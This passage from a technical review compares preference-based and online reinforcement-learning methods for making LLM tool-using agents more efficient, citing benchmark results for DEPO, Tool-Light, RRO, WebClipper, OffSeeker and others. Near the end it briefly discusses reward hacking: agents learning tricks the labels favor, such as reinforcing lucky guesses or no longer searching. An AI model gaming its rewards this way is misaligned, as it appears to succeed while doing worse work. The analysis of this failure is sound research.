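| Model and environment | Success | Tokens per attempt | Steps, all attempts | Steps, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BabyAI | 77% → 87% → 88% | 836 → 342 → 327 | 13.09 → 10.14 → 9.32 | 5.61 → 4.35 → 4.09 |
| Qwen, BabyAI | 47% → 58% → 75% | 2,062 → 1,199 → 893 | 22.51 → 22.81 → 16.67 | 5.98 → 5.67 → 7.03 |
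| Llama, WebShop | 47% → 48% → 50% | 840 → 776 → 633 | 6.38 → 8.96 → 7.80 | 6.50 → 6.88 → 6.83 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 44% → 54% → 56% | 1,014 → 886 → 726 | 6.34 → 8.18 → 7.73 | 6.25 → 6.88 → 7.35 |

The abstract's token reduction of up to 60.9% is the fall from 836 to 327, but plain KTO had already reached 342, a reduction of 59.1%. The abstract's other main figure, up to 26.9% fewer steps, is the Qwen model's fall from 22.81 steps with plain KTO to 16.67. The model's successful attempts got longer, from 5.67 steps to 7.03. Failed attempts averaged about 46 steps under both methods, as calculated from the table. The whole saving therefore came from failing less often, which benefits users, and not from finding shorter routes.

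In WebShop, both models took more steps than after imitation training but wrote fewer tokens per step, with the Llama model dropping from about 132 to 81. This would suit a developer who pays mainly for tokens but raise the bill for one who pays per page request. The Llama model's average reward, which includes partial credit, also fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

The other three benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH and SimulEq, test whether the training carries over to mathematics. Both models had higher average accuracy than the original models. The Llama model used fewer tokens and the Qwen model slightly more. DEPO also needs little data. With 245 trajectories, a quarter of the BabyAI set, it still cut tokens by more than 10% relative to imitation, averaged over the two models. Adding an equal penalty on undesirable trajectories to the bonus lowered success for both models and raised the Llama model's token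 use in BabyAI by 46.5%.

### Preferring longer attempts on hard questions

A rule that always prefers short trajectories can't teach an agent to make a tool call it wrongly skips. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, vary the rule with the question's difficulty. Their method, Tool-Light, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a search tool and a code interpreter. It starts with worked examples, then applies DPO to questions the original model got wrong without tools.

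Tool-Light combines ordinary sampling with branching to get varied attempts with little compute. To branch, it generates one attempt, finds the steps where the model's next-token predictions were least certain, and samples several continuations from those steps. It then builds preference pairs from these attempts in two stages.

At first, the preferred trajectory is a correct one that is short or uses few tool calls, and the rejected one is wrong and longer. If branching produced no correct attempt, a worked example is used as the preferred trajectory. DPO can therefore learn from a question where GRPO would have only failed attempts to compare.

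The trained model then attempts the questions again, and Tool-Light builds preference pairs from the results. For easy questions, the preferred trajectory is a correct one with few tool calls, and the rejected one is the wrong trajectory with the most calls. For hard questions, the preferred trajectory is the correct one with the longest reasoning, and the rejected one is the wrong trajectory with the shortest. Because every rejected trajectory is wrong, no pair favors a short success over a longer one. The pairs for hard questions also counter the unintended lesson that short trajectories are correct.

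Over ten sets of mathematics and research questions, the model averaged 58.0, compared with 56.6 for Tool-Star, an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning. The lead is small, and three of the ten sets are competitions with only 30 or 40 problems. The pairing rule had a larger effect. Choosing the preferred trajectories at random lowered the average to 53.6, and choosing the rejected ones at random lowered it to 53.9.

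Repeating the second stage stopped helping early. The average was 57.9 after one round, 58.0 after two and 54.1 after five. Chen, Dong and Dou suggest that later rounds produced fewer useful pairs and that the model overfitted to the training questions.

### Preferring single actions

A pair of whole trajectories doesn't show which step made the difference. *RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs alternative next actions from the same point in an attempt. It estimates an action's value by letting the agent finish the task several times from there and averaging the final rewards. It samples candidates for the next action until one has an estimated value at least as high as the previous action's. DPO then trains the agent to prefer the best sampled candidate to the worst.

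The stopping rule is justified because an action's value is the average value of the actions that could follow it, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. At least one of those actions must be as good as the average, so enough sampling will find one, although a noisy estimate can stop the search too early. If the first candidate passes, it is both the best and the worst, so the published algorithm has no contrast to learn from. Training therefore concentrates on steps where the agent's first candidate made success less likely.

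With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, RRO scored 62.91 out of 100 on WebShop and 55.08 on InterCode-SQL, a test of database queries. It sampled an average of 1.86 and 1.64 candidates, respectively, while always sampling five gave scores of 61.20 and 54.68. The candidate counts leave out the repeated runs needed to value each candidate, so they understate how often the environment had to run.

Like progress rewards, RRO trains the agent to prefer actions that raise its chance of success, but it doesn't train the agent to prefer short trajectories. Wang and colleagues don't report step counts or compare RRO with PPO or GRPO, so their results support using preference training to assign credit but don't show that it reduces the number of calls.

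### Cutting steps out of successful attempts

Even the shortest attempt in a log may contain wasted steps. *WebClipper* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes these steps and uses the edited attempts for supervised training, without preference pairs.

*WebClipper* uses a language model to turn each trajectory into a graph that links actions to the pieces of information they used and produced. An algorithm finds a shortest path from the question to the answer, then adds any earlier actions that path depends on. *WebClipper* repeats the analysis three times and accepts a set of necessary actions only if two results match. Where it has cut steps, a model rewrites the agent's next piece of reasoning to remove references to the missing results.

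The base agent was Tongyi-DeepResearch, which has 30 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, training on pruned trajectories cut tool rounds by an average of 21% and tokens by an average of 19.4%. On GAIA, rounds fell from 20.56 to 14.44 while accuracy stayed at about 68%. On BrowseComp, a hard browsing test, rounds fell from 63.7 to 56.5 and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 42.7%.

Careless pruning does much more harm. When a language model deleted the turns it considered redundant, BrowseComp accuracy fell to 22.0%. Prompting the agent to avoid repetition lowered accuracy to 37.3% and saved less than one round.

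Adding trajectories that had nothing to prune raised BrowseComp accuracy to 46.7%, but rounds fell only to 60.4. Training on the original, unpruned successful trajectories gave the same accuracy with 63.8 rounds. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from imitating successes on hard questions, and the reduction in rounds from pruning.

Pruning suits search because deleting one query leaves the results of the others unchanged. In a coding task, deleting an edit could invalidate every later test result, so the developer would have to rerun the shortened attempt.

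### Old attempts or new ones

DPO and GRPO use different losses, and they usually also differ in how recently their training responses were generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these differences by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varying how often the latest version of the model supplied new responses.

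| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, fixed responses | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, refreshing the data every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9%. Most of the gap comes from stale data rather than the preference loss. The experiments used ordinary text responses without tools, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agents. An agent's first few actions determine what it sees next, so fixed data may go stale faster for agents.

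New attempts are expensive for research agents. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent and spent about $350 on search fees in 50 updates, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of search requests also risked hitting the provider's rate limits. Their alternative, *OffSeeker*, trains on 33,000 worked examples and 21,000 preference pairs, with no search fees during training.

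Collecting the data costs money, however. At their price of $1 per thousand calls and average of 11.2 calls per task, 33,000 trajectories would cost about $370 if every call were a paid search. This estimate excludes discarded trajectories, the attempts used to build the preference pairs and the fees for proprietary models. Reusing a fixed dataset across many training runs lowers the cost per run.

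DPO raised *OffSeeker*'s score on all six benchmarks, from 47.6% to 51.5% on GAIA and by 1.0 to 2.4 points on the others. WebExplorer-8B, which was trained online, scored lower than OffSeeker on GAIA (47.6%) but higher on three of the six benchmarks, including BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese browsing test (31.8% against 26.6%). Online training had mixed results in the scores that Zhou and colleagues collect. It raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH but left DeepDive-9B at about 15%.

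Fixed data make it harder for an agent to discover better routes. Suppose the agent would find a one-search route to an answer in 1% of its attempts. Four logged attempts have about a 4% chance of including that route, and if they don't, no preference pair can favor it. An online run that samples hundreds of attempts will probably find the route and then make it more common. A stronger model can supply better routes when the data are collected, as DeepSeek-V3 did for DEPO. Pruning can produce a trajectory shorter than any in the log, but only from steps the agent took, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can't repair a poor search strategy.

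A trainer can apply the same preference to new attempts made during training. *SCOPE* (2026) compares the successful attempts in each online group and adds a larger bonus to the reward of shorter ones. In one setting of its formula, successes of 2 and 6 steps get 75% and 25% of the maximum bonus, while successes of 5 and 6 steps get 55% and 45%. Unlike in DPO, the size of the difference in length therefore matters. As the agent improves, an attempt must also be shorter to earn the same bonus. A group with no successes gets no bonus.

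In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. They shift the scores of successful attempts so that shorter ones get larger updates, the opposite of what DEPO's bonus does early in training. They also penalize a failed attempt less the longer it followed a successful route. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the full method improved success by 2.8% over GRPO for an 8-billion-parameter model, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the length preference.

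The weakness of fixed data also protects against some training failures. *BiasGRPO* (2026), a study of reducing bias in language models, repeats the common view that DPO is less prone to reward hacking and instability because it uses a precollected dataset. An agent trained offline can't try a trick, get a reward for it and then try it more often. It is also less exposed to the collapse in the number of calls that ended OTC-PO's largest run, because the old attempts it trains on still contain calls.

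An agent trained on preferences can still learn any trick that the labels favor. If the log includes lucky guesses, preferring short successes will systematically reinforce them. During offline training, the loss can keep falling even as the agent stops searching, so a developer has to run the agent on new tasks to detect the problem.

### A direct comparison on GAIA

Ye and colleagues reimplemented DEPO as a baseline for CARE-PO, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same tools and test for every method. This is the only direct comparison between DEPO and an online method that penalizes tool calls.

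| Training | GAIA success | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| DEPO, offline | 34.7% | 7.54 |
| OTC-PO, online | 40.6% | 5.01 |

DEPO lowered the success rate by 5.5 points and cut calls by less than 10%. Repeated runs varied by about one point, so chance in testing is unlikely to explain the drop. DEPO's gains in WebShop and BabyAI evidently don't transfer automatically to open-ended research with live tools.

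We can't conclude from this result that offline training is worse in general. Ye and colleagues say they followed the original paper, but they don't report where DEPO's trajectories came from, how many there were or which settings they used. These details matter because DEPO's labels depend on partial rewards between 0.7 and 0.9 and on a cut-off of seven steps. GAIA marks answers as right or wrong and gives no partial scores. The untrained agent also averaged more than eight calls, so a seven-step cut-off could have excluded many of its useful attempts.

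DEPO and OTC-PO also differ in their data, their losses and their treatment of length. The comparison does not include offline training without a length preference or DEPO with fresh attempts, so the drop could come from stale data, labels that favored short answers or the reimplementation.
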